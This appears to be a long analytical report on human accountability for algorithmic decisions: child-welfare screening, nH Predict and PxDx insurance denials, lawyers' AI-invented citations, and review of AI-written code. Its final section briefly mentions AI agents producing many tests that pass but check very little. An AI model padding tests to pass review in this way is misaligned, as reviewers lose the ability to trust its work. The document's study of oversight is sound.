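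Requiring a supervisor's approval for overrides could make them easier as well as harder. Seeking approval takes time and the supervisor may refuse, but a screener who gets it does not have to answer for the decision alone. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether supervisors readily approve reasonable requests or treat each one as a problem.

### Telling the motives apart

A hotline screener might send an investigator to a family for three different reasons other than believing, from the evidence she has examined, that the child is in danger.

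A child-welfare screener might see a high risk score of 19, read the file, and conclude that a neighbour made the report out of a grudge. She sends an investigator anyway because she would find it hard to defend ignoring the score. This is defensive deference. Telling her more about the program's weaknesses will not help, because she already thinks the score is wrong. She needs to know that her managers will judge an override by what she knew at the time and stand by her if it was reasonable.

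Or she might see the 19 and, because the scores are usually right, not read the file properly, which is automation bias. Promising her protection from blame would not reduce this bias and might make it worse. It would help more to give her enough time to read the file, have her practice on cases where the score is known to be wrong, or require her to record her own view before she sees the score.

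In the last case the score is 2, and she agrees the family is fine. She still sends someone, because if the child were hurt later, she could not bear to explain why she had relied on a computer and done nothing. This is defensive override, which means rejecting the AI mainly because a wrong acceptance would be harder to defend than a wrong override. Here the county would have to take responsibility for acting on low scores, much as Kentucky's legislature did for lenient bail. It could also count needless investigations, which frighten families and take staff time but rarely have consequences for the person who ordered them.

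Automation bias and fear of blame lead to the same final decision, so an agency can't tell from a log of decisions alone which problem it has. It could give staff old cases with the scores and ask for their opinions when nothing depends on the answer. Someone who accepts wrong scores even then is probably showing automation bias. If she rejects them in the exercise but follows similar ones at work, fear of blame is a better explanation.

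Making it safer for people to override an AI does not always improve decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) found that 90% of the bail judges in the study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. An organisation should check whether people's overrides tend to be right before encouraging them to disagree with an AI.

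### How good is the evidence for each?

Outside medicine, the evidence for defensive deference is suggestive. Besides the Kentucky evidence, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examines bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and shortly afterwards they went back to normal. Rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed. The timing strongly suggests that public scrutiny influenced the judges, but they may simply have wanted to look tough. A judge who wants to look tough will follow more recommendations to detain, whether or not she is using them to avoid blame.

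There is less evidence for defensive override. Kentucky's judges rejected about half of the recommendations for lenient bail. They may have feared making a visible mistake, but they may also have known things that the checklist left out or disagreed with the legislature about how much risk to accept. Albright mentions another finding by Angelova and colleagues, that judges become harsher after police arrest an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. News of the arrest could have made judges more afraid of blame for releasing someone, but it could equally have made them think crime was more likely.

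An experiment that changed only who is held responsible for the AI's mistakes would help separate these possibilities. Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, have registered one with about 400 participants, who forecast product demand. Some are told that they are responsible for the AI's errors, and others that an outside team is. If the first group relies less on the same, equally accurate tool, that would be direct evidence that people reject an AI's advice to avoid responsibility for its errors. A second experiment will test the separate effects of who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI's output. The registration lists an end date of December 2027 and has no results yet.

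## Health insurance denials signed by doctors

Before a US health insurer refuses to pay for care on medical grounds, a doctor who works for the insurer usually has to review the case. Many states require this, as does Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, for Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. In 2023, journalists described two systems in which doctors signed the denials but a computer program appeared to have largely decided the outcome beforehand. The companies dispute this, and by August 2026 no court had ruled on who was right.

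### Frances Walter's 16.6 days

In 2019, Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin, was recovering from a shattered shoulder in a nursing home. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired the company naviHealth to manage such stays. A naviHealth program, nH Predict, estimated that she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days, and on the 17th day the insurer stopped paying. Her medical notes showed that she was in severe pain and could not dress herself or use the toilet without help. Ross and Herman (2023) reported her case in a series for the health news site STAT.

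First, a case manager, typically a nurse or therapist, entered the patient's diagnosis and answered questions such as how much help the patient needed with eating. The program compared the patient with similar patients in a database of six million and produced an estimated length of stay and a discharge date. As that date approached, the case manager gathered the medical records and either supported a longer stay or referred the case to a medical director, a physician who could sign a denial.

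Two days before Walter's denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate in arguing that she had recovered enough for her coverage to end. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that Walter was owed thousands of dollars for over three weeks of care. By then she had spent her life savings. The judge found the denial unjustified but did not find that the program had made it.

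An estimate like this is a weak basis for ending one person's care even if it is accurate on average, because some patients will always need longer than the average. The physician Ziad Obermeyer also told STAT that some of the earlier patients will have left early because they could not afford to stay. The program would then treat their short stays as evidence of how long people need. When STAT asked, naviHealth could not point to a peer-reviewed study of the program's accuracy.

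### A target within 1% of the estimate

UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest US health insurer, bought naviHealth in May 2020. According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, case managers had a target in 2022 of keeping their patients' stays within 3% of the program's estimates. In 2023 the target became less than 1%. The target applied to a manager's patients as a group, so if the program estimated 100 days in total for ten patients, their combined stays could be no more than 101 days.

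One case manager had 27 patients on the day STAT described. If the program had given each of them 17 days, or 459 in total, a 1% margin would have allowed about four and a half extra days for all 27. A nursing-home association told the Senate about a patient whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran 16 days past the predicted discharge. Approving those 16 days would take more than three times the case manager's margin, unless other patients left early.

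A manager could also miss the target through bad luck. If the estimates were right on average and individual stays varied independently with a standard deviation of eight days (an invented figure), a group of 27 patients would go over the 1% margin about 46% of the time. Whether she met the target would therefore be weak evidence of how well she had judged her patients' needs.

Former case managers said that supervisors questioned them when patients stayed longer and that they could be fired for missing the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing her goals, including the one for length of stay, and for filing documents late. A naviHealth spokesperson replied that the 1% figure was based on company-wide data and was one of several measures. The spokesperson said that a supervisor would look into the reasons if someone missed it, and that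 the company did not apply it to individual patients or judge staff on it alone.

A target like this can in effect remove an employee's authority to disagree without changing her job description. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth's care coordinators may approve a longer stay but may not deny one. This favours patients on paper, since a denial requires a physician. But every extra day a coordinator approves counts against her target, while referring the case to a physician does not. Lynch and the other former managers said that most of the requests for more time they dared to make failed. Their motive for following the program resembles defensive deference, except that they feared a bad score at the end of the month more than blame for a mistake.

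The physicians should have been a check on this, but in 2021 staff complained that one physician kept overturning their recommendations to continue care. A supervisor answered that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager at naviHealth told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and that it trains its physicians to read all the documents in a case.

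### UnitedHealth's account

UnitedHealth says that physicians, not AI, make its coverage decisions. In its 2026 court filing, it states that only medical directors deny care, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient "without relying on nH Predict". The company says nH Predict is meant to help families and staff prepare for a discharge, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment. It has about 122 medical directors, who get eight to twelve weeks of training, and 2,000 care coordinators.

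The tool itself has some merit. Nursing homes used to profit from keeping patients too long, and most people prefer to recover at home. Several former employees told STAT that the program helped them understand what a patient would need, but they objected to how managers used it.

But UnitedHealth itself says that coordinators also use the estimate to help set the dates on which they review whether a stay is still medically necessary, although it says they choose the final date themselves. A patient with a low estimate may therefore be reviewed sooner than an equally ill patient with a high one. The main dispute is whether the estimate also affects the outcome of the review. Walter's record suggests that it did in her case, though that case involved another insurer and came before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth.

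UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay offers some further evidence. A Senate investigation found that it rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, according to testimony filed with the North Dakota Legislature (2025). The rise coincided with the company's use of naviHealth, which began in July 2019. But naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as a program, so stricter human reviewers could have produced the same rise.

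### PxDx and the batch signature

At Cigna, another large insurer, doctors signed denials for much smaller bills. In the autumn of 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna sent him a letter, signed by one of its medical directors, saying that the test was not medically necessary. ProPublica investigated the case with The Capitol Forum and reported in March 2023 that the medical director who signed the letter had denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month.

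The system behind the letter is called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It is closer to a lookup table than to what most people would call AI. Cigna keeps a list of tests and procedures and the diagnoses for which it considers each acceptable. An algorithm compares incoming claims with the list and flags any mismatch. Former employees said medical directors then signed the flagged denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

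Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company records. At that pace, the doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter would have spent about 40 hours on the 121,000 claims she denied in those two months. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. According to a later ProPublica article, reproduced by PNHP, a physicians' group that campaigns for national health insurance, Cigna also tracked more complex work and expected doctors to take four minutes to decide whether to approve a treatment in advance.

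Alan Muney, the doctor who helped create PxDx, said a conventional denial could cost an insurer a few hundred dollars to process, so it was often cheaper to pay a small claim than to review it. PxDx made denials cheap to process. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more denials and save about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $135 per denial. Muney argued that the list targeted unnecessary or even harmful care, which Cigna had a right not to cover.

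Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings by approving correctly coded claims automatically, and that it was "incorrect" to say the process let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so a refusal leaves the patient with a bill but does not prevent the care. In a statement quoted in Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, the company added that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx. Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the scorecards, which former Cigna doctors said recorded denials.

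### What the signature did

In both systems, the signature helped the insurer meet the requirement for a doctor's review and gave the patient a doctor's name, but it could not show who had made the decision. With PxDx, it seems fairly clear that the people who wrote the list did. If the former employees are right, the list's writers had decided, long before van Terheyden had his vitamin D test, that the test was unjustified for someone with his recorded diagnosis. They could have explained that rule, but the doctor named on the letter could not have explained why it should apply to him, because she had not seen his file.

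When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, which would leave about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials unchallenged, whether or not they were correct.

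At naviHealth, it is harder to say who made the decision. The program proposed an end date, managers set the target, a case manager chose whether to seek more time, and a physician signed. The physician could have stopped a wrongful denial by reading the file and disagreeing, so that signature meant more than one placed on 50 claims at once. If the physician didn't read the file, the signature made an unexamined estimate look like a medical judgement.

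The signing doctors only partly fit Elish's concept of a moral crumple zone. They had little influence over the workflow's design, and ProPublica published the names of three of them. But any doctor who signed files without reading them knew it and can fairly be asked why. The lawsuits are also against the companies. In those cases the signature tends to help the employer, because the company can point to a licensed physician who made each decision.

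### The lawsuits by late 2026

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. Their complaint alleges that more than 90% of patients' appeals against denials succeeded. No court has tested that figure, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be lower. A former case manager told STAT that after a patient won an appeal, she had to request new records immediately so that the company could issue another denial. naviHealth said repeat denials happen for several reasons, for instance because the patient's home has since been made safe.

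In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims continue because UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case now depends on whether the company kept that promise. Tunheim has not ruled on whether patients were entitled to more care.

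The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, required UnitedHealth to hand over evidence of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth must also hand over evidence of what its internal AI Review Board knew about nH Predict, but it does not have to disclose the program's source code or data. The magistrate judge did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, leaving that question for later in the case.

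The court has not yet allowed the patients to sue on behalf of everyone affected. Its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave them until 14 September 2026 to submit expert evidence for that step. In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence based on a doctrine that stops courts from second-guessing prices a regulator has approved. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) says the defence matters because the patients want compensation for premiums they say were too high for what they got.

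Cigna has had more success in narrowing the case against it, which patients filed in California in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd accepted evidence from a Cigna doctor and ruled that three of the plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The ruling supports Cigna's complaint that its critics blamed PxDx for denials it had not produced. It does not settle whether batch signing was lawful, and part of the case survived. The case had six named plaintiffs in May 2025. After another left in August 2026, two remained, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

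### What the doctor must now do

Some rules already seemed to forbid signing without reading. California required insurers to make a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of a claim. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped a program's output would have difficulty complying with state law. But neither rule specified what the doctor had to look at.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is more specific. A software tool may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that determination, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. A doctor who signed 50 denials in ten seconds would plainly break this rule. The law includes claims reviewed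 after treatment and applies to any "algorithm, or other software tool", so it covers even a lookup table, whether or not that counts as AI. It also bars tools from basing their output solely on data about a group of patients. It is less clear how this would apply to a program like nH Predict, which uses a patient's own details to find the group.

Other states passed similar laws in 2025. Texas's SB 815 prohibits an automated system from making an adverse determination "wholly or partly". Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and exercise independent judgement, without relying solely on someone else's recommendation. This would rule out batch signing, but the word "solely" means a physician could still glance at the file and rely mostly on a predicted date. Maryland's HB 820 resembles California's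 law and also requires insurers to report whether AI was used in their denials.

These state laws would have done little for Frances Walter, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans. It also exempts many employers' self-funded health plans from state insurance rules. Since January 2024, Medicare's rules have required Medicare Advantage plans to base decisions on each patient's circumstances. The agency that runs Medicare told STAT that a predicted length of stay "alone cannot be used as the basis to terminate" care and that a qualified clinician must reassess the patient first. The agency can fine a plan or stop it from enrolling new members, but Ross and Herman note that the fines are usually small for an insurer and that enrolment bans are rare.

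### Checking that a doctor decided

A regulator can't tell from a signature whether the doctor did any of this. It could ask her to attest that she had read the file, as some courts ask lawyers who use AI for attestations, but a doctor willing to sign unread denials might also sign a false attestation. Computer logs are better evidence because they can show whether she opened the records before signing and for how long. Cigna's scorecards suggest that insurers already collect some of this information. SB 1120 opens the tools to inspection, and Texas lets its insurance commissioner audit how insurers' reviewers use them.

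A long viewing time would not prove that a doctor had thought independently, since anyone can leave a file open. A regulator could therefore have outside doctors re-examine a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed, which would give a fairer error rate than appeals do. To test UnitedHealth's claim that its medical directors do not rely on the nH Predict estimate, the regulator could also have the estimate hidden from them, and from the notes they receive, in a random half of cases. If they denied care at the same rate and at the same point in a stay with or without the estimate, that would be good evidence that they were not relying on it. The test would miss any influence the estimate had earlier, when it helped determine which patients came up for review and when.

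Performance targets are also part of that earlier influence. SB 1120's provisions on AI don't cover targets, so an insurer could have a physician read every file with care and still penalise the nurse who approves too many extra days. To detect this, an inspector would need to see staff scorecards, bonus rules and dismissal records, much like the documents that the Minnesota court ordered UnitedHealth to produce. The simplest remedy would be to stop measuring staff by how closely they match the program's estimate.

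## Court filings drafted with AI and the lawyer's signature

A lawyer's signature on a court filing doesn't show whether the lawyer checked it, just as a doctor's signature on an insurance denial doesn't show whether she read the file. American courts deal with this by treating the signature as a certification that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into what the filing says. Lawyers now draft many filings with AI, which sometimes invents court decisions that look real. Judges have punished lawyers for citing these decisions. This is easier to defend than blaming a radiologist for a missed tumour, because anyone with a legal database can find out in minutes that a decision doesn't exist.

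### What the signature certifies

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 requires at least one lawyer to sign each filing in a US federal civil case, or the party to sign if they have no lawyer. Whoever presents the filing to the court certifies that, to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", existing law supports its legal arguments or there is a serious case for changing that law. A judge who finds a violation can impose a penalty no larger than needed to deter people from doing it again.

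This certificate applies equally whether the signer, a junior colleague or a computer program wrote the text, so a lawyer can't excuse a false citation by saying that an AI supplied it. Between the lawyer and the software, the lawyer bears the whole risk of a bad draft, because the software can't sign anything or lose a licence to practise, and its maker has promised the court nothing.

Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry, and a lawyer who reads a decision carefully but misjudges how it applies may still have made one. But an invented decision in a brief is strong evidence that nobody looked it up, because doing so would have shown that it did not exist.

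In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known early case, lawyers at a New York firm used ChatGPT to research their response to an airline's motion to dismiss their client's injury claim. The response cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned these decisions, the firm's lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). He ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions about such filings, lists a few earlier incidents but describes *Mata* as the landmark. According to its summary, Castel punished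 the lawyers partly for failing as gatekeepers and partly for refusing to back down.

### How nobody checked the brief in *Lacey v. State Farm*

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, research done with AI passed from one law firm to another before it reached the court. The sanctions order (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2025) includes sworn statements from three of the lawyers, so readers can follow the brief from its first outline to the signature.

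Jackie Lacey was suing State Farm, claiming that it had denied or delayed insurance coverage in bad faith. Two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented her. State Farm was withholding some documents as confidential legal communications, and the court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired judge, to manage that dispute. On 7 April 2025 he asked both sides for an additional brief, due a week later.

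Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was preparing for a trial that would start on the day of the deadline. To save time, he used Google's Gemini and two legal AI tools, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision, to create an outline of arguments and cases. On 9 April he emailed the outline to a partner and an associate at K&L Gates without mentioning that he had used AI.

The associate wrote the draft. He checked the additional cases he found in Westlaw, but assumed the cases in the outline had already been checked. He used to work at Ellis George and trusted its standards. The K&L Gates partner commented on the draft without checking the citations. On 13 April Copeland approved the text and said his firm would finalise and file it. The brief went to Wilner the next day with Copeland's signature.

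| Lawyer | Part in the brief | When he assumed someone had checked the outline's cases |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland, Ellis George | Made the outline with AI, approved the text and signed it | While K&L Gates was drafting |
| Associate, K&L Gates | Wrote the draft | Before Copeland sent the outline |
| Partner, K&L Gates | Commented on the draft | During Ellis George's final preparation for filing |

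Each lawyer had a plausible reason to think that checking was someone else's job. This is an example of diffusion of responsibility, in which people put in less effort or feel less responsible when several of them check the same thing. Researchers have also studied this effect in experiments.

About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way. At least two of the cases did not exist, and several quotations were invented. Wilner found the argument persuasive, or at least intriguing, and looked up the decisions to learn more. He later wrote that he had almost included the false material in an order.

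That afternoon Wilner emailed the lawyers about one case and one quotation that he could not find. Within about two hours they sent a new version that dealt with those two problems but left about half a dozen others. The associate's covering email said the two references had been "inadvertently included". Wilner learned about the AI only after he ordered the lawyers to explain, under oath, who was responsible and whether anyone had used it. He also told Copeland or the K&L Gates partner to check every citation personally. Within three days, both men and the associate had all personally checked them.

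One lawyer could have done the same check before filing. If looking up each citation and comparing it with the brief took five minutes (an invented figure), checking all 27 would have taken two and a quarter hours.

The firms argued against most of the sanctions Wilner was considering. They said that the mistakes were honest, that the legal points were correct even where the citations were not, and that State Farm had suffered no harm. K&L Gates added that its lawyers had used no AI, had no reason to doubt their co-counsel's research and had not signed the brief. Ellis George said Copeland had expected the people drafting the brief to check the cases.

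Wilner rejected these arguments. He found that the lawyers had collectively been reckless while trying to influence his decision, conduct the law treats much like bad faith. He named three failures: the undisclosed use of AI, the missing citation check and, perhaps worst of all, the second version, which still contained errors after he had warned them. He refused to consider Lacey's briefs on the issue and denied her request for the documents. He also ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, with $26,100 covering his own fees and $5,000 going towards State Farm's legal costs. He did not punish any individual lawyer, because he thought their apologies were sincere and the episode was "a collective debacle".

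The signature therefore did not determine who paid. Wilner held K&L Gates responsible even though nobody there had signed. He relied on several powers besides Rule 11, including a court's inherent power to punish bad faith.

Copeland does not fit Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. He knew that AI had produced some of the research, he had read the California State Bar's guidance on its risks, and he could have delayed signing until someone had checked the citations. He accepted responsibility without reservation. The associate had less information, and Wilner wrote that sending him and his colleague the outline without disclosing its origin "realistically put those professionals in harm's way". Still, a lawyer drafting a brief should check its cases wherever they came from, as the associate acknowledged. Lacey had the least control and lost the motion, although Wilner said she was clearly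 not at fault.

### Sullivan & Cromwell's checking rules

The two firms in *Lacey* had no agreed procedure for checking each other's research. Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, had internal rules on checking AI output but still filed a motion containing invented material in April 2026.

Sullivan & Cromwell filed the motion in a New York bankruptcy case involving Prince Global Holdings. It misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed decisions and cited a case that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026), which dates the filing to 9 April. Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner spotted the errors. Andrew Dietderich, co-head of Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring group, learned of them on 16 April and wrote to the judge two days later, Above the Law (2026) reports.

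The firm trains lawyers to use AI and requires them to verify its output. In his letter, Dietderich called these policies "clear and rigorous", according to Futurism's *Prestigious Wall Street Law Firm Humiliated When Its AI Use Is Discovered*, but admitted that the team had not followed them. Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the firm also failed to review the citations properly. The firm then filed a corrected motion and rechecked all its other filings in the case. It found no further errors that it attributed to AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026).

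The motion also asked for *ex parte* relief, an order that the judge can make without first hearing the other side. Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look for false citations, and in this case they found them. But a judge may grant an *ex parte* request before those lawyers have read it, so the signer's own check matters even more than usual.

The firm apologised but did not disclose which lawyers were responsible, so outsiders can't tell whether somebody ignored the policy, ran out of time or thought a colleague had done the check. Each problem would need a different remedy. More training, for instance, would do little to help a lawyer who knew the rule but had an hour to finish an emergency motion.

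Futurium's opinion piece *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers* goes too far in presenting the case as conclusive proof that human review cannot catch convincing AI errors. Sullivan & Cromwell admitted that it had not reviewed the citations properly, and lawyers at another firm caught the mistakes. The piece is more persuasive when it argues that a signature can make someone liable even though the checking it stands for never happened. Sullivan & Cromwell had money, training and a written policy, but these did not ensure that anyone checked the citations.

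### How many cases there are

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026. He finds them through tips, targeted searches and software that extracts and labels information from decisions. He generally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, though he makes some exceptions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The count therefore leaves out false citations that nobody noticed or that no judge discussed.

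On 10 October, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases in the database, about two-thirds, were in the United States, according to the AI vendor Vaquill. Charlotin told Robert that his coverage is strongest there because court information is easier to get, so the figures don't show that American lawyers are more careless than others.

Many of the people responsible for court filings with AI hallucinations are not lawyers. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* cites a LawDistrict analysis in which 60% of the US cases involved people representing themselves. Rule 11 applies to them too, but they have no professional licence to lose and may not know that an AI can invent a case.

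Charlotin's quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Less than eight weeks into the fourth, he had logged 117. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, though some of it may reflect the time it takes him to find recent decisions. He doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered". That seems fair given how many documents courts receive, but nobody knows how many false citations go unnoticed.

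### Disclosure, certification or no new rule

Some judges require lawyers to disclose AI use. In June 2023, Judge Michael Baylson in Pennsylvania ordered lawyers in his cases to do so and to certify that they had verified every citation. Disclosure gives the judge and the other side a reason to check the filing more closely. In *Lacey*, it might have led the K&L Gates lawyers to check the outline, but only if they had learned about the AI while still drafting. A notice attached to the finished brief would have come too late unless the rule had prompted someone to ask about AI earlier.

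Disclosure also becomes less useful as AI use becomes routine. In a 2026 survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law students working at firms over the summer said they used AI at work. If almost every filing carries the same notice, judges can no longer use it to decide which ones to check. Lawyers may also be unsure what counts as AI use, since the research services they already rely on now include AI. Exempting these services would be risky, because leading legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% in a 2025 study, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

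A second approach is to require an attestation, a signed statement that the signer has done something specific, in this case checked the citations. According to UNC Law Library, the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules to require filings to include verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". This requirement covers human mistakes as well as AI ones and avoids disputes over what counts as AI. It also specifies the task, whereas Rule 11 refers only to a reasonable inquiry. Under such a rule, Copeland would have had to vouch for all 27 citations, which might have led him to ask who had checked them.

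The main objection to a further signature is that it adds blame without adding checking. A lawyer who looks nothing up may sign again, like a doctor who signs denials without reading them. Copeland thought someone had checked the citations, so he might have attested in good faith that they had been checked. The same nine errors would then have reached Wilner, and Copeland would have faced a clearer charge of making a false statement.

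A court could ask who checked each citation and when, which would make it harder for a lawyer to sign the attestation on the assumption that the citations had been checked. Nobody in *Lacey* could have truthfully answered those questions for the cases from the outline. Requiring copies of the decisions would be weaker, since the lawyers in *Mata* submitted fake ones, but links to official court records would be better than copies.

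Other courts have added no rules about AI. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit proposed a certificate about AI in 2023 but decided against it the following year. Supporters of relying on existing rules can point to Ohio, where the state's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended the lawyer Arleesha Wilson in November 2026. WVXU's *Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspends lawyer for citing fake cases* (2026) reports that she had cited four invented cases and made false statements when a judge asked where they came from. John Ferrell, who chairs the state bar association's grievance committee, said guidance on AI would be useful but that much of the problem "falls pretty neatly within the existing rules".

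The existing rules give judges enough power to punish, but they are less effective at making a busy lawyer check before filing. Rule 11 already applied to the lawyers in *Mata* and *Lacey*, and Copeland knew from the State Bar's guidance that he had to double-check AI research. According to Legal Reader, penalties for similar errors range from a warning to suspension. A lawyer in a hurry may therefore decide to take the risk.

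To test whether an attestation works, researchers could compare false citations in Florida before and after its rule with those in states that didn't change their rules. Florida's numbers alone would be misleading, because false citations are falling elsewhere too. Without such a comparison, the case for a plain attestation is modest. It takes little effort, but it probably would not have prevented what happened in *Lacey*.

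Courts could also do some of the checking themselves. Free Law Project, which published Hicks's article, builds free tools for comparing AI's legal work with real court records. A court could run every new filing through such a tool and return any citation that it can't match. This would catch invented cases before a judge relied on them, whoever had signed the filing, but it would miss other errors. In the LawDistrict analysis, 53% of 3,609 errors were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Software could search an opinion for a quotation, but someone would usually still need to read the opinion to judge whether the brief described it fairly.

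### When it is fair to blame the signer

A lawyer who signs a brief containing an invented case usually has both the control and the knowledge that blame requires. They can look up the case before filing, find out with near certainty whether it exists, and refuse to sign until they have. Few other people who check AI's work are in such a strong position. A radiologist may look hard at a scan and still miss the tumour, and the hypothetical reviewer with 400 items in a shift had no time to check most of them.

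This argument is weaker for subtler errors. To discover that a brief misdescribes a decision, a lawyer has to read the decision, which can take much longer than confirming that it exists. Hicks also warns of AI-written arguments that subtly hurt the client, and a lawyer could verify every citation in a brief without noticing one. If AI tools continue to invent fewer cases, subtle errors will make up a larger share of those that remain, and it will be less obvious that the signer should have caught them.

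The signer may also have had very little time. Lawyers from other states often work with a local lawyer who is admitted to practise in the court. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* covers a Delaware case in which a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had violated professional conduct rules over AI-invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors anyway. Sparing him the sanction seems reasonable. He could have refused to let the brief be filed unchecked, but a missed deadline might have hurt the client more than a bad citation.

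## AI-written code and the engineer who approves it

An engineer approving a code change can't verify it as quickly as a lawyer can check that a cited decision exists, which can take only minutes. Code can run without errors and still fail in a situation nobody tried. Software teams have therefore long relied on a second person to read each change before it goes live, and AI now writes much of the code that person reads.

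In code review, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, which shows the lines added and removed and explains their purpose. Automated tests run on the change, and a reviewer reads it, asks questions and sometimes requests corrections. Once the reviewer approves the change, the team merges it into the shared program. The project's history keeps both names, so if the change breaks a website six months later, colleagues can see who wrote it and who approved it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, describe an unwritten bargain behind code review, in which programmers make their changes easy to review and reviewers give those changes their limited attention in return.

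### When an AI agent is the author

An AI coding agent can write the code, the tests and the description, and open the pull request. A person usually assigns the task but may not have read the result, in which case the reviewer is the first human to read the code rather than the second. If she asks, for example, why the code skips empty orders, the person who assigned the task may not know. The agent can generate an explanation, but unlike a colleague, it won't be accountable for the code next year.

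In October 2026, Rahman and colleagues reported a survey of 239 people in 31 countries who had experience of code review. Nearly four in five had reviewed at least ten AI-authored changes. About 78% said they had more changes to review since such submissions became common. The researchers also asked how willing they would be to accept a change that had passed its automated tests without asking for more explanation. The table gives the share who were likely or very likely to accept it:

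| Type of change | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Refactoring | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. Tests may not reveal an accidental change in behaviour, so the reviewer relies heavily on the author's word that there isn't one. That may be why the gap is widest for refactoring. The true effect of AI authorship is probably smaller than these gaps suggest, because the AI question always came second and asked specifically about additional *human* explanation.

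Many respondents wanted a person to take responsibility for the code before they would start reading it. About 42% looked for evidence that a known human would maintain it, and 32% looked for an explicit statement of ownership. Only 19% applied the same criteria for starting a review regardless of who wrote the code. One respondent described reviewing "the submitter's work, not the model's output". Others said they had become more suspicious of tests because an agent can quickly produce many that pass but check very little.

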